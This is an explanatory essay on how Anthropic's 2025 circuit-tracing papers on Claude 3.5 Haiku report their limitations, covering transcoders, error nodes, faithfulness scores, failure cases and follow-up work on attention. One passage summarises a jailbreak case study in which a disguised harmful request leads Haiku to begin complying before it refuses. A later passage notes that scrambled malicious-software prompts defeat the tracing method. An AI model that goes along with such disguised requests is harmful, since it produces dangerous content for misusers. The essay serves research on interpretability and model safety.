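# Limitations sections as an honesty norm in interpretability research: Anthropic's 2025 circuit-tracing papers

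## Circuit tracing and the risk of overstating a partial explanation

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network's outputs by the computations inside it. On 27 March 2025 the AI company Anthropic published two papers in this field about its own language models. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out a method for following the steps a model takes from a prompt to an answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model Anthropic released in October 2024, and describes how the model plans rhymes, adds numbers and refuses harmful requests.

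Both papers also devote many pages to what their explanations leave out, which makes them a good case for studying how researchers should report an explanation they know to be partial. Full disclosure might keep readers from mistaking a partial account for a complete one, but readers might also remember the diagrams and skip the caveats.

Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's team had shifted much of its effort from fully decomposing models to work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. The 2025 circuit-tracing papers are still unusually detailed about their own gaps, but judging that detail requires knowing how the method works and where it loses information.

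### How the method works

A language model reads text as tokens (words, pieces of words, or special characters) and outputs one new token at a time. At each token position it keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, and each layer in turn adds to those numbers. Attention layers move information from one token position to another. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process information within each position, using many simple units called neurons.

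Trying to work out what each neuron does mostly fails, because a typical neuron responds to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many of them. Ameisen and colleagues therefore work with what they call features, which are learned units that are active on few inputs and often match a concept a person can name, such as the word "digital" or the state of Texas.

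The features come from a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a second network that the researchers train to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP layers. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the features at that layer take the values

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell})$$

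where JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. The transcoder's estimate of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ then adds up what all features so far have written there:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Training reduces the squared difference between the transcoder's estimate and the true output, and a penalty on activity keeps most features inactive most of the time. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

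The researchers build the replacement model by substituting the transcoder for the original model's MLP layers. It only roughly approximates the original, and its errors compound from layer to layer. To study a single prompt, they build a closer approximation, called the local replacement model. According to *Circuit Tracing*, they run the original model on the prompt, record its attention patterns and the factors by which it rescales the residual stream, and hold these fixed. They then correct the transcoder's output at every position and layer by adding the difference between it and the original MLP's output.

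The local replacement model now gives exactly the same output as the original because the correction is the difference between the two. The match is therefore no evidence that both models reach the answer in the same way, and the paper says explicitly that they may not. It compares the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and drifts away from it elsewhere.

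What the freezing buys is simplicity. With attention held fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier parts of the computation, and researchers can draw those contributions as a graph. The nodes of this attribution graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the likeliest output tokens, and error nodes, which stand for the parts of the MLP outputs that the transcoder failed to reproduce. The edge from a source $s$ to a feature $t$ has the strength

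$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

that is, how active the source is, times a weight that sums up all the direct paths between the two. Adding the edges that arrive at a feature gives its value before the threshold. Error nodes have edges going out and none coming in, so a trace that reaches one stops there.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Pruning keeps the nodes and edges that most influence the output. At the default settings, it cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and reduces the behavior explained by about 20%. The pruned graph still often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, too many for anyone to take in, so the researchers manually group features that seem to play the same role on the prompt into "supernodes". They also tried grouping features automatically, but found no method that covered the cases they needed.

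The resulting graph is a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers suppress or inject a group of features partway through the original model's computation and observe how other features and the answer change. With attention frozen, the direct effect of one feature on the next is almost certain to match the graph, so the informative effects are those further along the chain. Lindsey and colleagues give the most weight to changes in the model's output.

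### The Dallas example

The introductory case in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Haiku completes it with "Austin" with 98% probability. A person would get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. A model might do the same, or it might have memorized the ending from a similar sentence in training.

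The attribution graph contains features for the word "capital", including one that responds to the same idea in Turkish, Hindi and Indonesian. It also contains several features related to Texas, and others that push the output towards "Austin" or the names of capitals in general. In the main route through the grouped features, "Dallas" features, with some contribution from "state" features, activate "Texas" features, while "capital" features activate "say a capital" features. The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups together raise the probability of "Austin", partly by acting on the output directly and partly through a "say Austin" group.

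There is also a shortcut edge that runs straight from "Dallas" to "say Austin" without passing through Texas. So Haiku seems to reason in two steps and take a shortcut at the same time, and the paper says so.

The suppression tests are consistent with this explanation. When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features barely changed, and the model switched to other state capitals (Albany at 34%, Sacramento at 33%). When they suppressed "say a capital", the model stopped naming capitals.

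A more striking test was to swap one place for another. The researchers took the "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland, injected them into the Dallas prompt, and suppressed the "Texas" features. Haiku now answered "Sacramento". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports five such swaps:

| City in the prompt that supplied the features | Features injected in place of Texas | Injection strength | Top output |
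|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland | California | 2× | Sacramento, 97% |
| Savannah | Georgia | 2× | Atlanta, 78% |
| Vancouver | British Columbia | 8× | Victoria, 92% |
| Shanghai | China | 8× | Beijing, 66% |
| Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople, 93% |

This is good evidence that Haiku has an intermediate Texas step and that the step affects the answer. It's weaker evidence about how much the step normally contributes. The researchers set the "Texas" features to minus two times their usual value rather than just switching them off. Ameisen and colleagues explain that they often need to overcompensate in this way before the output changes much, and they suspect this is because their interventions capture the mechanisms incompletely. An intervention that strong could override the shortcut however large its usual effect, so the swaps don't show how much each route normally contributes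 to the answer "Austin."

### What drops out between the model and the diagram

The Dallas diagram is a hand-simplified part of a pruned graph, and that graph describes an approximation to the model. Each step from the model to the diagram leaves something out. Most people who see the diagram will conclude something like "Haiku works out that Dallas is in Texas, then recalls that the capital of Texas is Austin," which isn't exactly false but is incomplete.

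The first loss comes from the transcoder, which fails to reproduce some of the MLP computation. That remainder ends up in error nodes, which nobody can interpret. Even where the transcoder reproduces the outputs well, it may compute them differently from the original model. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer show a path of seven Copenhagen features, one after another. The cross-layer transcoder combines them all into features at the first layer. The resulting graph is far easier to read, but it no longer shows a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. If the original model contains such a chain, the simpler graph misdescribes the model.

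The local replacement model uses corrections to reproduce the original model's output, but the corrections don't explain the computation they stand in for. The method also freezes attention, so the graph can't explain why the model moved information from one token to another. The Dallas graph, for example, can show that information traveled from "Dallas" to the end of the sentence, but not why the model attended to "Dallas." Both the corrections and the frozen attention patterns are specific to one prompt, so the graph alone doesn't show what the model does when the same question is worded differently.

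The graph shows only active features. A feature that matters because something else has suppressed it doesn't appear unless a researcher already suspects it and adds it. Pruning removes more from the graph, using thresholds that Ameisen and colleagues chose by hand and call arbitrary.

The last losses come from human judgment. One feature in the "Texas" group responds to law and government in Texas, and one in the "say Austin" group responds to landmarks in central Texas. The labels describe only the side of each feature that seems relevant to this prompt. The finished diagrams also leave out what the papers call "boring" parts, such as features that merely indicate that an arithmetic prompt is about numbers, even though the model needs them. For this reason Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure how much of the model's behavior the finished diagrams account for, so the 20% loss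 from pruning applies only to the pruned graph.

Lindsey and colleagues describe their diagrams as "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications". The Dallas evidence supports roughly the following claim, which is much harder to turn into a headline: on this prompt, an approximation to Haiku contains a route to "Austin" through Texas features and a direct route from Dallas, and altering the Texas features in the real model changes the answer roughly as one would expect from the first route.

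The difference between a partial and a complete explanation hardly matters when the question is how a model names a state capital, but it matters a great deal if someone wants to check a model for deception or hidden goals. Lindsey and colleagues hope their method will be used this way, but they warn against "exaggerating our methods' readiness" for it, because the present method could easily miss the computation that made a model dangerous. A reader who assumes that a diagram shows the whole mechanism may conclude that a model is safe because nothing alarming appears in its diagram.

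### Two precedents from earlier interpretability research

The worry about persuasive labels is older than circuit tracing. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied single neurons in the language model BERT. They used the standard procedure of feeding in a large set of sentences, finding the ones that activate a neuron most, and looking for what those sentences share. With questions from Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 in the last layer asked about the meanings of songs, so it looked like a neuron for song titles.

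The researchers then ran neuron 221 on sentences from Wikipedia, and the top examples were sentences about historical events that began with a date. On sentences from novels, the top examples described people pulling documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of bags and pockets. Other neurons behaved similarly. Annotators found a pattern in the top sentences for 80% of the neurons they examined, against 14% for sentences drawn at random, but each neuron averaged about 2.5 different patterns across four datasets. The most damaging result came from a control in which random directions in the model's internal space, which nobody had reason to think meaningful, yielded patterns 82% of the time.

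Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed the illusion partly to the datasets, each of which covers a narrow range of language, and partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together, so the top examples in almost any direction resemble one another. They advised researchers to test interpretations on several datasets.

Anthropic's researchers had more evidence for labeling features in 2025. They looked at weaker activations as well as the strongest, at the tokens each feature promotes, and at its connections in the graph, but they still got labels wrong. Two-digit addition is one of the few tasks on which they could check a feature on every possible input, and there Ameisen and colleagues found that they had made "numerous mistakes" when labeling from text examples alone. For example, they had labeled a feature that detects a 6 and a 9 being added as one that represents any sum ending in 5.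 They can't check labels this way for vaguer subjects, such as refusals, and they expect the errors there to be worse.

Interventions give some protection, since a wrong label should lead to wrong predictions, but researchers have disagreed about how much. Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that some methods of intervening on a model's internal activity could themselves create interpretability illusions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) answered in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that, under the definition behind this warning, even intuitive and desirable explanations would count as illusions.

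A more encouraging precedent comes from Anthropic itself. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied induction heads, parts of the attention layers that continue a repeated pattern: if B followed A earlier in the text and A now comes up again, they make B more likely. The paper's hypothesis was bold. It held that these heads might account for most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads further into a text. Before giving their arguments, Olsson and colleagues printed a table that graded the evidence for a modest version of the claim and for the bold one:

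| Claim about induction heads | Small models with attention only | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They contribute the majority | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The evidence is weakest in the column for large models, the one most readers would care about. In small models, the researchers could knock out induction heads and see in-context learning fall. For the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models, they relied mainly on correlations, which they said could be confounded. They expected such indirect evidence to become common in the field and wanted to "establish a norm of reporting it even when it is not fully conclusive". That norm covers publishing uncertain evidence with its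 strength marked, which is narrower than a duty to list everything a method misses.

The grading has held up well, as it was still an open question three years later how much of in-context learning is due to induction heads. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compared their contribution with that of function vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task, and treated the two kinds of head as distinct but correlated mechanisms.

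## How the papers measure what their explanations miss

Olsson and colleagues rated the strength of their evidence in words. The circuit-tracing papers also measure how much of a computation goes unexplained, and most of these measurements are based on the error nodes.

### What an error node contains

At each token position and layer, Ameisen and colleagues subtract the transcoder's estimate from the true output of the original MLP:

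$$e^{\ell} = y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell}$$

These corrections become the error nodes of the attribution graph. The graph has one for each MLP layer at each token position, so a ten-token prompt in a model with 17 MLP layers has 170 of them.

The researchers chose to draw the correction as error nodes, so anyone who clicks on a feature can see how much of its input is unexplained. An edge from an error node has the same units as an edge from a feature, so readers can compare the two directly.

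A small 18-layer research model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the interactive graph in *Circuit Tracing*, the two largest inputs to a feature that promotes "DA" are a "digital" feature (0.098) and an "analytics" feature (0.083). The third largest is an error node from layer 12 (0.071), and four smaller error nodes also push the feature up or down. The simplified diagram of this prompt shows none of these error nodes.

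Ameisen and colleagues list error nodes as one difference between their graphs and those two earlier groups had built from transcoders. Error nodes are now a standard part of the tooling. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), an open-source library for making these graphs, computes the effect of every error node along with the effects of features and tokens.

Error nodes only cover what the transcoder fails to reproduce. Mislabeling a feature or freezing attention doesn't create one, so a graph with few error nodes can still have feature labels that are badly wrong.

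### Two scores for a whole graph

To score a graph, the researchers first ignore the signs of the edges and rescale them so that the inputs to each node sum to 1. Call the resulting matrix $A$. The strength of a path through several nodes is the product of its edges, and the matrix

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

adds up the paths of every length between any two nodes. From this the researchers read off how much each node influences the output tokens, with likelier tokens counting for more.

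The completeness score is the share of inputs that come from features or tokens and not from error nodes, where each node counts in proportion to its influence on the output. If node $t$ has influence $m_t$ and takes a share $\epsilon_t$ of its input from error nodes, then

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_t m_t (1 - \epsilon_t)}{\sum_t m_t}$$

The replacement score is stricter. It is the share of paths to the output, weighted by strength, that start at the prompt's tokens rather than at an error node.

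Suppose a graph has a single output with probability 1. The output takes 0.8 of its input from a feature F and 0.2 from an error node, and F takes 0.75 of its input from a token and 0.25 from another error node. Only one path leads from the token to the output, so the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60. For completeness, the output has a weight of 1 and F has a weight of 0.8:

$$\frac{1 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.75}{1 + 0.8} = \frac{1.4}{1.8} \approx 0.78$$

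So the same graph is 78% explained by the completeness score and 60% by the replacement score. The gap widens as paths get longer. In a chain where every node takes 90% of its input from the node before it, completeness stays at 0.90 at any length, but the replacement score falls to $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$ after five steps.

Shorter paths seem to explain most of the difference in replacement scores between cross-layer transcoders and the older kind, which researchers train separately for each layer. On a prompt about patent examiners that the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", the cross-layer graph scores 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. The per-layer graph scores almost the same for completeness, 0.78, but only 0.37 for replacement. On a different prompt, the average path was 2.3 steps long in the cross-layer graph and 3.7 in the per-layer one. Compounding the completeness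 scores over these path lengths gives about 0.60 for the cross-layer graph and 0.40 for the per-layer one. Both are surprisingly close to the published replacement scores, given that the path lengths come from another prompt.

Neither score shows whether the missing part matters. An error node that supplies 5% of the input could carry the information that determines the answer. Ameisen and colleagues treat the scores as a guide for comparing transcoders and flagging prompts that the method handles badly, and say they aren't fundamental quantities to optimize. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) tried to train transcoders directly on the replacement score, but the results were unstable and noisy.

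### The published figures and their conditions

In the harshest test, the researchers run the replacement model without the corrections and check whether its most likely next token matches the original model's. For the 18-layer model, with a transcoder of 10 million features, it matches 50% of the time. To filter out "boring" tokens, they use only prompts on which the original model's top prediction was correct but had a probability below 80%, so the figure applies to moderately hard predictions and not to text in general.

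*Circuit Tracing* gives this 50% figure in its introduction but doesn't mention the filter or the model it applies to until later. A reader who stops at the introduction could easily think the figure applies to Haiku, whose transcoder is less accurate. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model has a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%, with 88 features active on an average token. Haiku's has an error of 21.7%, even though it has three times as many features in total.

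Pruning costs more. The paper shows one prompt, another made-up acronym, at four pruning thresholds:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruned nodes count as errors here, so at the default setting 30% of the weighted input comes from nodes the reader can't see or can't interpret. Selecting a few groups of features for a diagram then leaves out more.

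All of these graph scores come from single prompts and are hard to compare across set-ups, so a completeness score means little without the model, the prompts and the pruning threshold. Draye and colleagues report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 for transcoders on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, well above the scores for the "telephone" example. Yet their transcoders explain only 70 to 80% of the variance in the MLP outputs, which is no better than Anthropic's.

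### Testing the graph against the original model

A graph could have a completeness score of 0.95 and still describe a mechanism that the model doesn't use, because the score is calculated from the graph alone. Testing whether the model uses the mechanism requires interventions on the original model.

On 20 prompts, the researchers removed each feature in turn, measured how much every later feature changed, and compared these changes with the influence the graph assigned to each pair of features. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph ordered the pairs exactly right and 0 would mean no relation. The graph's influence scores also predicted how much removing a feature would change the model's output, and did so better than the feature's direct edges or its activity alone.

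It would be wrong to read 0.72 as 72% faithful.

The comparison covers only the order and size of effects, not whether one feature raises or lowers another. It also holds attention fixed in the original model, so it misses effects that pass through changed attention patterns. The 0.72 combines direct effects, which are almost certain to match the graph, with effects further down the chain, so it probably overstates the graph's accuracy somewhat.

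In a broader, whole-model test, the researchers make the same small change in the 18-layer model and in its local replacement model, then measure how the change spreads through the later layers of each. One layer later, the two results have a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated) and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The difference in direction alone would produce an error of at least $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$, so the change in the replacement model is roughly the right size at this layer.

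After that the errors compound. The directions drift apart gradually, while the sizes can go wrong "catastrophically", perhaps because the local replacement model fixes the rescaling that would normally limit activity. More worryingly, larger transcoders reconstruct the MLP outputs better but do slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size, so lower reconstruction error evidently doesn't guarantee a more faithful mechanism.

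These results seem at odds with the case studies, where interventions mostly worked as expected, and Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this. But the case studies were an easier test. The researchers usually changed a whole group of features at once, checked whether the effects went in the right direction, and tried several ranges of layers before reporting the one with the largest effect. They also chose the intervention strength by trial, often pushing features to negative values, as in the Dallas example. In the "DAG" prompt, setting the "say _A" group to minus one times its usual value barely affected the answer, and they had to use minus five times to get a visible effect.

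The addition example shows how easy it is to read too much into a successful intervention. Haiku correctly answers 36 + 59 with 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for a final 6, it answered 98, as if both last digits were 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The paper reports both results and advises taking such "numerology" with a grain of salt.

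### Tracing circuits without a transcoder

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces circuits directly through the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. The method runs the original model unchanged and uses a simplified version of it only when working backwards to estimate how much each neuron contributed. Because it doesn't reconstruct the MLPs' outputs, it has no reconstruction error and needs no error nodes.

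Their main test uses sentence openings such as "The secretaries near the cars", after which the model should prefer "have" to "has". They keep the highest-scoring neurons, set all the others to their average values, and check whether the preference remains. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve it almost perfectly. They also remove the chosen neurons and check whether the preference disappears. They call this second measure completeness, even though its best possible score is 0.

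Earlier researchers had found that neuron circuits were far too large. Arora and colleagues attribute much of this to measuring the MLP's combined output. Measuring the activity of individual neurons inside the MLP instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better method of assigning credit closed the remaining gap between neuron circuits and circuits built from learned features. They also repeated the city-to-capital case study on a Llama model and found small sets of neurons that seem to map a city to its state.

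The approach removes only reconstruction error. Its backward step still freezes attention patterns, so it can't explain them either. The explanation still omits everything outside the circuit, even if Arora and colleagues can measure how little that matters for the task. And 200 neurons can control a choice between two verb forms even if many of them do unrelated things elsewhere. Such mixed roles were the original reason for replacing neurons with features. Ameisen and colleagues had expected graphs of raw neurons to be useful, but in their comparisons cross-layer transcoders did better on every measure. Their neuron baseline discarded weakly active neurons to keep the rest interpretable, whereas Arora and colleagues keep whichever neurons matter most, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

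### Does training reward unfaithful explanations?

Conversely, a transcoder could have no reconstruction error and still get the mechanism wrong, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread later described a toy model, built to compute absolute values, in which transcoders diverge from the true mechanism. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, which grew out of a one-week research sprint, argues that the training objective encourages this divergence.

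The researchers built a two-layer network by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer computes the two XORs and the second combines them. They then trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced both layers perfectly using only first-layer features. Eight of them acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly into the second layer's output. In the original network, removing the link between the layers breaks the computation.

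Every error node in this example would be zero, so the completeness and replacement scores would both be a perfect 1, but the graph would still show one step where the network takes two.

The incentive comes from the penalty that keeps features inactive:

$$L_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_{i} \tanh\left(c \, \lVert W_{dec,i}^{\ell} \rVert \, a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

Here $\lVert W_{dec,i}^{\ell} \rVert$ is the length of the vector formed by joining feature $i$'s decoder weights for all layers. Writing equally strongly to four layers instead of one only doubles this length, since $\sqrt{4} = 2$, and the tanh function flattens out for large values. Activating separate features in the later layers usually adds a larger penalty. An early feature can therefore write the end result directly into later layers, skipping the steps in between, with little added penalty. The replacement score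 is also biased toward skipping steps, because a shorter path passes through fewer error nodes.

It is less clear whether this happens much in real language models. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders spread their active features fairly evenly across layers. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contribution to the top output came from features in the first two layers of the cross-layer transcoder. Both results fit the theory. But they would also appear if the transcoder were working as Anthropic intended, merging features that the model merely repeats and amplifies from layer to layer. The researchers call this evidence indirect because nobody knows the true circuits in these models.

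One commenter on the post cared about unfaithfulness only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing the toy transcoder on values other than the 16 it was trained on. The researchers replied that two different circuits can give the same answers on every input, and that the purpose of a transcoder is to show how the model reaches its answers. Another commenter had already tried one of the proposed fixes, a separate penalty on what a feature writes to each layer, on transcoders for Qwen 3. It had little effect on the distribution of active features across layers.

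## The failures and limits of scope that the papers report

A completeness score describes a graph already chosen for publication, so it doesn't measure how often the method produces a useful graph. In a note on limitations in their introduction, before any results, Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that the examples they highlight are successes and "undoubtedly a biased sample", because the tools can reveal some mechanisms and not others.

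### What a quarter of the prompts means

The figure of a quarter is a subjective estimate. Lindsey and colleagues say it is difficult to quantify precisely, and their note doesn't include the number of prompts or a test for what counts as satisfying. Interpretability researchers also chose prompts they thought worth trying, so the fraction would probably be lower for a random sample of what people ask Haiku.

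The one-quarter figure is the share of prompts on which the researchers learned something that satisfied them, not the share of Haiku's computation that the method explains. Even in the successful cases, they write, their discoveries capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Still, a rough success rate is much better than none. Someone who reads one successful case study after another will naturally assume that the method usually works, and the note corrects this by reporting about three failures for every success.

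Lindsey and colleagues describe their examples as "existence proofs". One well-tested example is enough to show that a mechanism occurs in the model, but not how common it is. In the poetry case, Haiku was given the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before the second line began, and changing them there changed the ending. This is strong evidence that Haiku planned that rhyme. But the researchers report in a footnote that they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. The transcoder may have lacked the right features for the other half, or Haiku may not always plan, and the graphs can't show which explanation is right.

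The introduction doesn't keep to this standard throughout. Shortly before the note, Lindsey and colleagues write that Haiku "routinely uses multiple intermediate reasoning steps". "Routinely" is a claim about frequency, which a biased sample of existence proofs can't support. They are stricter in the later limitations section, where they limit their claims to the specific examples and add that even those probably involve further mechanisms they didn't see.

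Selection could also have affected the interventions if the researchers had run many and kept the cases that came out well. They say they tried to run these tests only after choosing a case, and that they fixed their feature labels and groupings before measuring the results. Both precautions help, but the researchers did not preregister their hypotheses (record them before starting the study) or make a blinded comparison. They disclose this when they ask whether the method revealed mechanisms they wouldn't have guessed, and say their "subjective answer is yes". The poetry case is probably their best support for that answer, since they began it expecting Haiku to improvise the rhyme at the end of the line.

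Lindsey and colleagues also report an intervention whose result contradicted the graph. Based on the graph, activating a feature for unknown names should have made Haiku decline to answer a question, but it didn't. They describe such failures as uncommon in their case studies.

### Six conditions under which the method fails

Lindsey and colleagues list the kinds of cases in which their graphs provide little insight:

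- The reasoning has no single crucial token. A graph explains one output token at a time, while many answers depend on reasoning spread over sentences or paragraphs.
- The prompt is long. The researchers had not applied the method to prompts of more than about a hundred tokens, partly because of engineering limits and partly because longer prompts can produce more complicated graphs.
- The model takes many internal steps. The tracing loses information at every step, and the errors compound.
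- The prompt is unusual. The transcoder is less likely to have learned features for obscure names or disguised language, so error nodes dominate the graph.
- The question is why the model did not do something. Graphs leave out inactive features by default.
- The answer copies an earlier word. The graph then shows just an edge from that word to the output.

This list is more useful than the one-quarter figure because a reader can check a new prompt against it. A model working through a difficult problem over several pages meets the first three conditions. Anthropic said in its public announcement that even a prompt of only tens of words takes a few hours to analyze, so prompts that meet none of the conditions still take work.

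### Graphs that skip the interesting step

Ameisen and colleagues publish prompts on which their method fails. Two of them involve attention, which the method holds fixed. The researchers write that they found many cases in which holding it fixed made their graphs "essentially useless".

The simplest example is the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph contains edges from "Sally" features to "say Sally" features and to the output. These edges show that the model says "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, which anyone could have guessed from the prompt. They don't show why the model attended to that word and not another. In small models, this is done by an induction head, a kind of attention head that Olsson and colleagues studied in 2022. It attends to "Sally" because the word before it, "Aunt", matches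 the current word. Older methods could show this matching, and Ameisen and colleagues concede that their own method is in this respect "a kind of regression".

The second prompt is a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, with the options 1776, 1945 and 1865. Haiku correctly answers B. The graph attributes this mainly to a feature that is active on tokens following "(B)", and doesn't show how the model picked 1945.

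The researchers then investigated by hand and found three features that seemed to mark the correct option. Ameisen and colleagues separate what they knew about these features from what they were guessing. They knew that attention controlled the choice, because freezing attention kept the answer from changing, and that activating the "correct answer" features on option C made Haiku answer C. They didn't know whether these features directly influenced where the model attended, whether one attention head was responsible, or whether another mechanism was operating in parallel.

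A case study of a jailbreak (a prompt worded to get around a model's refusals) has the same gap. Haiku starts to comply with a disguised harmful request, then refuses when it begins a new sentence. In the graph, "new sentence" features help produce the word "However" that opens the refusal. When Lindsey and colleagues set these features to zero with attention frozen, Haiku mostly dropped the "However" and refused directly, but when attention was free to change, it went on complying. Whether the intervention made Haiku safer therefore depended on whether attention was frozen, and the researchers concluded that the key mechanism ran through attention and didn't appear in their graphs.

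### What later work on attention fixed

Four months later, some of the same researchers returned to these prompts. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended attribution graphs to explain why an attention head attends where it does.

Before choosing where to attend, a head gives each pair of positions a score. If $x_q$ is the residual stream at the position that receives information and $x_k$ is the residual stream at a position that might supply it, the score in a standard attention layer is

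$$s = x_q^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, x_k$$

where $W_{QK}$ is a fixed matrix belonging to the head. The researchers write each residual stream as a sum of features, with activities $a_i$ and directions $v_i$, plus a bias and an error. Multiplying this out gives

$$s = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, a_j\; v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j + \text{terms with biases and errors}$$

Each term in the sum shows how much a pair of features, one at each position, raises or lowers the score. Sorting the terms by size shows which pairs matter most. The researchers also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph, to find which heads' scores to examine.

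On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the important heads attended to names in general and, more specifically, to names of aunts and uncles. An earlier set of heads had moved information about "Aunt" onto the "Sally" token, where features for first names interacted with features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr.". To test this, Kamath and colleagues suppressed the aunt-and-uncle features on "Sally" only in the attention scores of the selected heads. Haiku then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

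The multiple-choice prompt largely confirmed the earlier guess. The relevant heads tend to attend to "correct answer" features in any context, and do so more strongly when the prompt calls for a multiple-choice answer. Moving those features to a wrong option moved Haiku's answer to that option. Kamath and colleagues then tried to find out how the model had marked 1945 as correct. The graph pointed to features for 1945 and for the end of the war, but beyond those, error nodes obscured the inputs. So the new method explains how Haiku selects the option it has marked as correct, but explains much less about how it decides which option that is.

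A new example shows how much the original graphs could miss. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. The researchers expected the model to work out a banana's color and then compare it with the color in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. Features on the word "banana" were fairly similar in both prompts, yet they led to opposite judgments. The prompts differed clearly in which attention heads carried the information, with one set responding when the color matched the fruit and another when it didn't. The same heads seemed to help check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23. A graph that adds up the contributions of all heads would hide the difference between the two sets.

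Kamath and colleagues report that they still have to look for inhibitory effects by hand. These effects matter because positions compete for a head's attention, so explaining why the head attended to one word can require explaining why it did not attend to the others. They also left aside the role of word order, which probably matters if a text mentions several aunts.

Information can pass between two transcoder features in distant layers through a huge number of chains of attention heads. To avoid this, the researchers replaced the transcoders with sparse autoencoders, networks that break the residual stream into features at every layer, and connected only features in neighboring layers. Each edge can then pass through several heads in parallel but not through a chain of them. However, the effects that pass through MLP layers are no longer linear, and that linearity was one of the main attractions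 of the original design. The resulting explanations may be harder to interpret or more specific to a single prompt.

### Error nodes and inactive features

Ameisen and colleagues also describe a failure with a source other than attention. Haiku refused a request for malicious software disguised with scrambled letters and erratic capitals, but the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the refusal features because almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node. They don't find this surprising, since the text was so unlike the transcoder's usual material. But people who want to misuse a model have good reason to write prompts like this, so the method is weak on the inputs that safety researchers might most want to understand.

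The graph also leaves out inactive features, which can matter a great deal. Haiku seems to have a default circuit for declining to answer questions. When a question mentions somebody familiar, such as Michael Jordan, other features suppress the "can't answer" features in this circuit. To explain why the model makes up an answer about someone it has little information about, a researcher therefore needs to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive. The relevant inactive features are hard to find because tens of millions of features are inactive on any prompt.

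The researchers got around this by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and examining the features that at least one prompt in each pair activated. This worked, but they had to think of the right comparison first. Ameisen and colleagues admit that this loses some of the method's main benefit, which is letting researchers explore a computation without already having a hypothesis.

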